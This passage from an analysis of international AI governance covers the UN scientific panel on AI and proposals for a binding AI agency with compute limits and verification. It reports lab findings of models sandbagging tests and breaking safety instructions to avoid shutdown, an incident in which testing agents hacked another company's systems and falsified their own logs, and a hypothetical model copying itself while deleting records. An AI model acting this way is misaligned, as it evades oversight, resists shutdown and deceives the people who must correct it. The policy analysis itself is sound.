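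The Panel must also leave out military AI. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interpreted this as excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology in the military domain. It can study how a terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, but apparently not how an army might.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and he recommended 40 to the Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and he had to balance regions and sexes. Members serve as individuals for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government.

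The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Fifteen are from the UN's Western electoral group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has 38% of the seats but about 15% of the UN's member states. Americans and Chinese together hold 10% of the seats, though by the Panel's figures their countries have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Unlike the IAEA's Board, the Panel can do without reserved seats for the most technically advanced states because it imposes no obligations on them.

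On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States asked for the vote, and only it and Paraguay opposed the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote.

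### Two days of talks a year

The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups together for up to two days a year. It cannot make rules. Its two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a child safety pledge and a Global Fund for AI. At a UN summit in the same city that week, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior UN telecommunications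 official, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable for now. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be closer to a negotiation, because its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI.

### Evidence that may arrive too late

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report's main warning is about what the co-chairs call an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

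The Panel gives several reasons why the evidence is late. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Some models' training data included the answers to public tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so they could hide their abilities. In laboratory experiments, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow their instructions. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

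AI is advancing so fast that any delay is a serious drawback. The Panel cites a study that found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports, and more than a thousandfold in six years, about the time climate scientists take to complete a full set of reports.

A panel that only reviews research can shorten only part of this delay. It can bring findings to governments sooner, but it cannot run the missing tests or make a company release results. On the evidence dilemma, the Panel cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review that Bengio also led and that appeared five months earlier. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for that review. The UN Panel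 added little new science on this point. The gain was mostly in what Scharpf calls input legitimacy, because the Panel's members came from more countries and the Assembly had appointed them.

### Reception and doubts about independence

At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Some other coverage had a different emphasis. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* gave much of its space to the risk that countries without advanced chips and data centres would become consumers of AI that others control.

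The most detailed criticism came a week later from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism did not come from hostility to the idea. They objected that the Panel was supposed to record scientific disagreements but instead published a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so readers cannot tell whether 39 members agreed on a finding or 25 did. They also pointed out that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and their associates. And they asked why the most advanced models and catastrophic risks got more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems.

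Money was another concern. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four of the 40 members as working mainly for large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies.

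None of this shows that a donor or employer changed a finding. But WHO lost trust after the 2009 influenza pandemic because it concealed who its advisers were, even though an official review found no wrongdoing. The Panel's members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Doing so would take little time and would not weaken the experts' control of the text.

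### A brief on a real incident

On 21 September the Panel issued its first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control had now come together outside a laboratory. The conditions are a goal the AI's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it.

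The Panel thought the most immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Such a brief gets less scientific checking than the annual report, but this one gave governments an independent account within the same season, and no government had to approve it. If every government's approval had been necessary, the United States could have blocked criticism of an American company.

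### What government approval adds and costs

The UN panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies founded in 1988. Scientists write the IPCC's full reports, which run to thousands of pages. Each report also has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates and the lead authors discuss sentence by sentence until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments can soften or delete a finding but cannot easily falsify it.

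This gives governments a sense of ownership. A delegation that has accepted a sentence about rising seas will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty talks. But the effect has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from welcoming that report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

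Government approval can also remove content. In 2014 governments approving a summary cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the figures would count against them in negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Line-by-line approval slows reports down, but not by much. A set of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, most of it spent on writing and several rounds of review, and an approval session usually lasts only a week or two. The greater danger is that governments that control the process can stall it. In 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the next IPCC reports should appear. An AI panel that lost a year to such a dispute would miss a whole annual report.

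While governments were still negotiating the Panel's terms, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise between scientific rigour and political legitimacy. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, drawing on four working groups. A council of 40 states, elected by the Assembly, would approve the experts and the final report. The council would have seats for each region and, by custom, would include the leading AI countries.

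Under the proposed rules, the experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states, voted to change it. Any state, including the United States or China, could add a footnote of dissent, but none could remove a sentence alone. Approving the whole report would also require a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block approval. They might use that power to bargain for changes that they lacked the votes to make.

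| | IPCC summary | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' power over the text | All must accept each line | 27 of 40 can change it | None |
| Options for one government that objects | Block the line | Add a footnote | Criticise the report afterwards |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | One year |

Governments gave the Panel more independence than Morse and colleagues had proposed. They have no council and no approval stage, and their formal influence over the Panel's membership ends once the Assembly has appointed the list. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted a modest channel for government guidance and more say over nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Poorer states,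 with few AI scientists of their own, may have seen such a channel as their best chance to shape the agenda. Without it, the Panel is faster and harder to censor, but governments can ignore its report with less embarrassment when they took no part in writing it.

### Too much for Washington, too little for others

The United States objects to the UN having a role in AI at all. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At the February vote, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

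This is wrong as a description of the Panel, which cannot regulate anything, but it is more plausible as a prediction. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Guterres likewise used the launch of the AI report to call for shared rules. A government that opposes such rules has some reason to resist the body that might build the case for them. But that is also a reason to send good scientists to it, and two of the Panel's 40 members are American.

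Others complain that the Panel can do too little. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argues in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no staff where companies build the technology. British and American government institutes test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, but the UN's other 191 members have no such assurance. In June 2026 an American export order made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The US government then let about 100 American institutions use the more capable one, according to Accascina. The Panel had no part in these decisions, which affected people in every country. He wants a small UN unit to test models, which would be a step towards the bodies others have proposed, with powers to inspect or to make binding decisions.

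The Panel's own findings support this complaint. If assurance about safety depends on developers' goodwill, so does a body that cannot demand their records. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements "mostly powerless" and doubted that they could raise the alarm about a looming catastrophe. The brief on OpenAI suggests the Panel can raise an alarm, at least after an incident becomes public, but it is much less likely to detect an incident that a company keeps quiet.

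Defenders reply that a panel without powers can include everyone because it threatens no one. Chatham House itself considered the UN's arrangements the most inclusive in the world and thought imperfect cooperation better than none. The votes partly support this argument, since Russia, China and America's allies agree on little else at the UN but backed the Panel, and they would be very unlikely to let its 40 members into their laboratories. But the Panel's lack of powers did not win over the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power and objected about as strongly as it might have objected to an inspectorate.

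American opposition harms an advisory body less than it harms one that needs governments to cooperate. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons could not remove any warheads because nuclear-armed states stayed out of it, but an American senator can read the Panel's report even if her government opposes the Panel. The harder problem is that the Panel reports to a two-day meeting that cannot make decisions. By contrast, the ozone treaty's experts had influence because governments had agreed to review the treaty's limits regularly and had a procedure for tightening them.

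The Assembly, where the United States has one vote and no veto, may reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027. The United States has more influence over who serves on the Panel, because the Secretary-General recommends the members and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and under the present rules his successor will recommend the members who take over in February 2029.

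## Proposals for an international AI authority with binding powers

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the IAEA. Guterres soon supported the idea. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many different problems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). That search has since revived. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. The UN's scientific panel can only tell governments what researchers know, whereas such an agency might cut off a country's supply of chips or stop a company from training a model.

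### Inspecting data centres, grading countries, capping chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the proposal that most resembles the IAEA. Companies would have to notify their own governments before starting a very large training run (the months-long computation that produces a new model) and report how they used their data centres. An International AI Agency would monitor each country's system, and later audit and inspect the data centres themselves. A country without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of government institutes that already test AI models, so its first experts would probably come from there. He thinks this could take years or decades to build.

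Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying countries, borrowing from international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. Certified countries would restrict imports of AI products from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised hardware. A country might have to apply both rules to keep its own certificate, which would stop members from quietly trading with outsiders. The ozone treaty used trade bans similarly.

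Trager (2026) developed the idea in *Foreign Affairs*. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 group of rich countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. FATF judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, rather than inspecting banks itself, and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks often stop dealing with the worst countries, because a mistake could cost them billions in fines. FATF has 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

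Trager thinks a similar body for AI could start within months. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision. Companies that rent out computing power would check their own systems for violations and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. The United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay. In practice, that would give each a veto, perhaps even over a finding against itself.

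Other researchers want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that only a prohibition would be enough, because nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how a pause could work. They would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and build the limit into the hardware. For example, some chips would not work in large groups, and others would need a licence that the authorities renewed periodically. A registry would track chips from the factory onwards, and an expert panel would regularly revise the limit.

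The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft of an international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and supervise any group of more than 16 high-end chips. It would also ban research that brings superhuman AI closer. Members could respond to serious violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the agreement.

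| | Belfield's inspectorate | Trager and colleagues' certification | MIRI's draft ban | Trager's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of governments, if it copies the IAEA | States that agree on the standard | A coalition led by the US and China | A core group, by consensus |
| Work for experts | Audit data centres, test models | Assess countries' rules | Track chips, check their use | Assess countries' laws |
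| What binds | National rules, which the agency checks | National rules | A treaty ceiling on training | National rules |
| Penalty | No advanced chips | Limits on AI trade | Sanctions, at worst force | Public listing, limits on AI trade |
| States outside | No advanced chips | Limits on AI trade | Pressure to stop as well | Limits on AI trade |

FATF's standards change more behaviour than many treaties do, although they are not binding in international law. FATF's pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks. In 2025 its blacklist contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Nobody has tried this method on a country as powerful in finance as the United States is in AI.

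### What inspectors could count

Advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has six to 59 manufacturers.

The lower the ceiling on training runs, the fewer chips an inspector would have to find. Assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. They would fill a large building and use a great deal of electricity. A run of 10^24, MIRI's ceiling, takes only about 320 chips for the same period, and these would fit in one room. Sixteen chips would need about five years to complete that smaller run, which helps explain why the draft exempts smaller groups of chips.

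A chip registry would also have gaps, as the IAEA's plutonium accounts do. If the world had 20 million such chips and the registry lost track of 1%, the missing 200,000 could carry out six runs of 10^26 operations at once, or more than 600 runs of 10^24.

An inspector who finds a chip learns much less than one who finds highly enriched uranium, because the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to translate hospital records. Testing the finished model is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that an inspector can measure uranium without being able to build a bomb, but cannot reliably judge an AI whose abilities exceed the inspector's own. Tests may reveal a dangerous ability, but a model that passes them could still have one.

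Rost scored the IAEA and five existing AI arrangements on six qualities. He rated the IAEA strong on accountability and on dividing work between national and international authorities. He rated its resilience adequate, and also its legitimacy, because nearly every state has consented to it. He found it strained on correcting violations, since a state can leave the NPT, and on protecting members from domination by the five nuclear powers. AI companies' voluntary safety commitments failed on four of the six qualities, including legitimacy. Rost notes that these are one person's ratings. AI reformers most want to copy the IAEA's accountability, but it might be among the hardest qualities to transfer because it depends on physical measurement.

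*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. It looks for an AI equivalent of each and assesses how feasible that equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon. It discusses three in detail.

- She rated an open database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible. The IAEA refreshes its own version twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
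- Voluntary reporting by companies, for example of misuse or the results of safety tests, got a medium rating. Companies already publish some of this, but they decide how much.
- A complete, confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre got a low rating, because it would require a central body with the power to demand one.

The most feasible of these tools therefore needs no new authority, but the inventory, which is the closest to nuclear accounting, would require an authority that doesn't exist. Krawec takes no position on whether governments should create that authority. She recommends combining several sources of information, as the IAEA does, so that one can expose errors in another. That seems especially important for AI. Trager says that in the OpenAI incident the UN panel examined, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. The company's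 own logs would have misled an inspector, but a cloud provider's figures might not have.

### Rules that age within months

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has hardly changed since 1945, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a sixth every year, then after two years a training run at a ceiling of 10^24 operations would produce a model that would once have taken 36 times as much computing. To keep the rule equally strict, experts would have to lower the ceiling to less than 3 × 10^22 operations, which about nine chips could reach in 90 days, and no inspectorate could find every group of nine chips.

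The calculation is probably exaggerated, because gains measured on large runs may not carry over fully to tiny ones. Still, it explains why MIRI's draft bans research as well as training. Verifying a research ban would mean monitoring what scientists write and discuss, which is far more intrusive than counting machines. Belfield accepts that his own proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary.

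Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise limits quickly, and suggest lowering them whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI law without full approval from the European Parliament. International bodies are mostly slower. Members of the IAEA have been trying to enlarge its board since 1999. Even the ozone treaty's adjustments normally take effect six months after the UN notifies members. At the same assumed rate of progress, a ceiling would be two and a half times too high after six months.

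### Private owners and the nuclear record

Fortune (2026) calls nuclear arms control the wrong comparison because governments built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because private companies also own many nuclear power plants, which the IAEA inspects under agreements with governments.

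The American export order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that governments can also act quickly against AI companies. Persuasion treats the order as a sign that Washington has begun to take the danger seriously. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants the government to have milder options too.

Private ownership causes more trouble with confidentiality. A single data centre may serve thousands of customers in many countries, who would not want foreign inspectors near their data. Trager avoids this by having the owners report, but they would be reporting some of their best customers. He answers that if every member country required the same reporting, a customer could not avoid being reported by moving to a rival.

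Some critics doubt that the nuclear regime is worth copying. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the NPT, and argues that most American allies went without it because they trusted the United States to defend them. The article probably gives inspection too little credit, but it is right that states give up weapons more easily when they get something in return. Trager would give better access to advanced models and computing power to countries that meet the standard. That might satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals, but one that wants it for its army would worry that the suppliers could withdraw access.

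### A small club or a body for everyone

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A pact between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

In the earlier example, a hazard has a 1% monthly chance of causing catastrophe, and states can have either a partial agreement after two months or a perfect universal treaty after 36. If the hazard is proportional to computing power, a pact between the United States and China leaves a tenth of it uncontrolled. The cumulative risk under that pact stays below the risk under the treaty for 342 months, or more than 28 years. A pact that includes everyone except China keeps its advantage for about 228 months, and one that includes everyone except the United States for only 47. On these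 figures, it makes little sense to delay an agreement until small states join, or to proceed without the United States.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is if training keeps getting cheaper or someone steals a finished model. States excluded from a club of advanced AI powers would also bear risks they had no part in accepting. For example, two governments racing to develop AI might agree on a limit that suits them both but exposes everyone else to a danger most people would refuse. Hatz reports the criticism that such clubs could divide the world into those with AI and those without, as the nuclear regime did with the bomb. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* explains that governments, particularly those of rich and poor countries, disagree about what makes AI dangerous. A club would probably concentrate on its own members' fears, such as engineered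 viruses and runaway AI, while a poorer country might worry more about depending on foreign companies.

Trager prefers a wider group because other countries have leverage over the United States and China. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Germany makes optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. These countries could refuse to export to a country that failed the standard. He thinks the body would be worth creating even if the United States and China stayed out at first, since their companies would have to follow its rules to keep their customers and suppliers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose argument PYMNTS summarises, want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. They hope for a common plan before an AI summit in Geneva in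 June 2027.

This would give smaller powers real influence, but through trade pressure, which Buchanan and Keohane would hardly count as free consent. It could also fail because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and would hesitate to cut off its chip supplies over a safety rule.

China has argued for a body open to everyone. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, supports the proposal and calls for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. It also criticises some countries for using export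 controls to gain a strategic advantage. It would therefore be hard to persuade China to accept a system based on withholding chips, at least while the United States decides who gets them.

A UN agency would have powerful supporters. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called for nuclear-style regulation of AI while running for UN Secretary-General. He has been Argentina's candidate since November 2025 and came second in the Security Council's straw poll on 5 November 2026, with nine votes in favour. Báo Gia Lai's *Cuộc đua Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc bế tắc* reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 12 in favour and three against. After eight rounds the five permanent members still had not agreed on anyone, and VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế* reported that a ninth was due on 20 November. Governments have always chosen a new Secretary-General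 before the previous one's term ended. If the same five governments had to approve the head of an AI agency, they might well leave that post empty too.

### Washington and Beijing

Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* describes the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if both slowed down, but whichever slowed alone would fall behind, so each has a reason to continue whatever the other does. The fear of falling behind is credible because the race is close. Lee cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But he also thinks China's leaders have a reason for restraint, because an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten their rule.

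The United States and China have made a few limited agreements. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

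An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful long before any treaty, since each would hear of an accident from the other instead of guessing from intelligence reports, but it would do little to slow a race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The warning signs look easier to agree on. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that a Chinese state-backed laboratory, the EU and a company in the United Arab Emirates have all adopted rules aimed at extreme risks. The American approach also covers testing but rejects compulsory licences. The brakes are harder because both governments would have to let outsiders see what runs in their most secret data centres. Trager sees little hope of a binding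 treaty on the pace of AI for now.

### Objections to rule by experts

An expert body works best on questions that experts can answer, and AI experts disagree widely on the most important one, which is how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of this happening within 30 years at 10% to 20%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, but well over a third of respondents gave at least 10%.

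When disagreement is this large, the voting rule matters even within a panel. Suppose governments have told 15 experts to stop any training run with more than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Eight experts put the chance at 0.5% and seven put it at 15%. By majority vote the run continues, but the experts' average estimate is about 7%, well above the limit. Expertise in AI doesn't settle whether to vote or average, because that choice depends on how much weight to give a worried minority.

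Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that build it. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary, predicts that such people would end up running any international committee, since experts who opposed the idea would not want to join. This is a good point, and Lee similarly suspects that some calls for restraint come partly from market leaders who want to keep newcomers out. The commentary also argues that nobody could verify compliance in China. That claim is too strong, because satellites can detect the heat from large data centres, though not what the chips are computing.

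The ozone treaty's panels worked well with industry engineers as members, partly because engineers whose employers sold substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals had reason to correct the others. The leading AI companies have no such opponents in their own industry. All of them would gain from a rule that only very rich companies could afford to follow, so an AI panel would probably have to limit how many of its members work for these companies, as well as require members to disclose their interests.

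In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the small field that studies human extinction is unrepresentative of the people it wants to protect. In their view, its most influential work rests on a "techno-utopian" morality that most people don't share, which gives enormous weight to a vast, technologically advanced future. Such values can enter unnoticed when researchers define a catastrophe or choose which risks to study. They can also make extreme remedies, such as mass surveillance, look reasonable. Cremer and Kemp wanted a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

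In 2023, Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments use for road safety, already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes, even if it counts only people alive today. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole case depends on unusual values, but it does not settle who should decide. Two people who both want to live may still disagree about how much growth, medical progress or privacy to give up for a slightly better chance of survival.

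Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give that decision to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about 350 from India or China and only about 40 from the United States. Few bodies could match its input legitimacy, but the United States, which has most of the computing power, would have little reason to obey it. An assembly would also need months to learn and deliberate. It could reasonably set the acceptable level of risk in advance, such as the 2% in the example above, and leave experts to judge whether a particular run exceeds it.

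Governments would also have reason to seek control of a body that could halt AI development. A government that controlled it could stop foreign rivals' work while exempting its own military, and officials could leak one company's secrets to another. The danger grows if the states that control the body are also building AI. Besides the agency and the chip agreement, Belfield discusses a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models themselves. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies. China, however, would see a system that restricted its chips while its rivals built the most capable AI much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

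### An urgent order to stop a training run

Suppose a company is 40 days into a 90-day training run when a cloud provider notices that the model has been copying itself to other machines and deleting the records. The company thinks it can fix the problem without stopping the run.

Under Trager's standards body, the provider would report to its own country's regulator. If the regulator were worried, it could order a halt within days, much as the American government took Anthropic's models offline. The international body would contribute the duty to report and the law behind the order. If the government refused to act, perhaps because it feared losing the race, the body would have to list the country as failing the standard. That would require consensus in the core group, so the United States or China could block it. Even if nobody objected and the decision took only two months, the training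 run would have finished ten days before the decision, so the trade limits would affect only the next model.

A treaty requiring licensed chips could stop the run itself. If the chips needed a new licence from the international authority every 14 days and its director withheld the next one, the run would end by day 54 at the latest, even if the company or its government objected. However, some of the hardware is not yet ready for use, and a government might have a stock of older chips that work without a licence. If it moved the run to those, the authority could only ask its members to impose sanctions or use force. Against a nuclear power, this raises the British government's 1945 objection that enforcement would mean a major war.

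The director would also stop many harmless runs. If one of 200 large runs a year were dangerous, a warning system that caught 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones would produce about ten false alarms a year and, on average, slightly less than one correct one. With that many false alarms, companies might tolerate a two-week stop, but not a permanent one. As in the Kadi cases, the authority could act first and hold a hearing afterwards.

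If the members need consensus after the hearing to extend the halt, the host country can block the extension and restart the run after two weeks. If they instead need consensus to lift the halt, any rival can keep the run frozen indefinitely, as one Western veto could restore the sanctions on Iran. A double majority, one among the states with most of the computing power and one among the rest, would avoid both outcomes only if the first group had more than two members. If it contained only the United States and China, each could still block the other.
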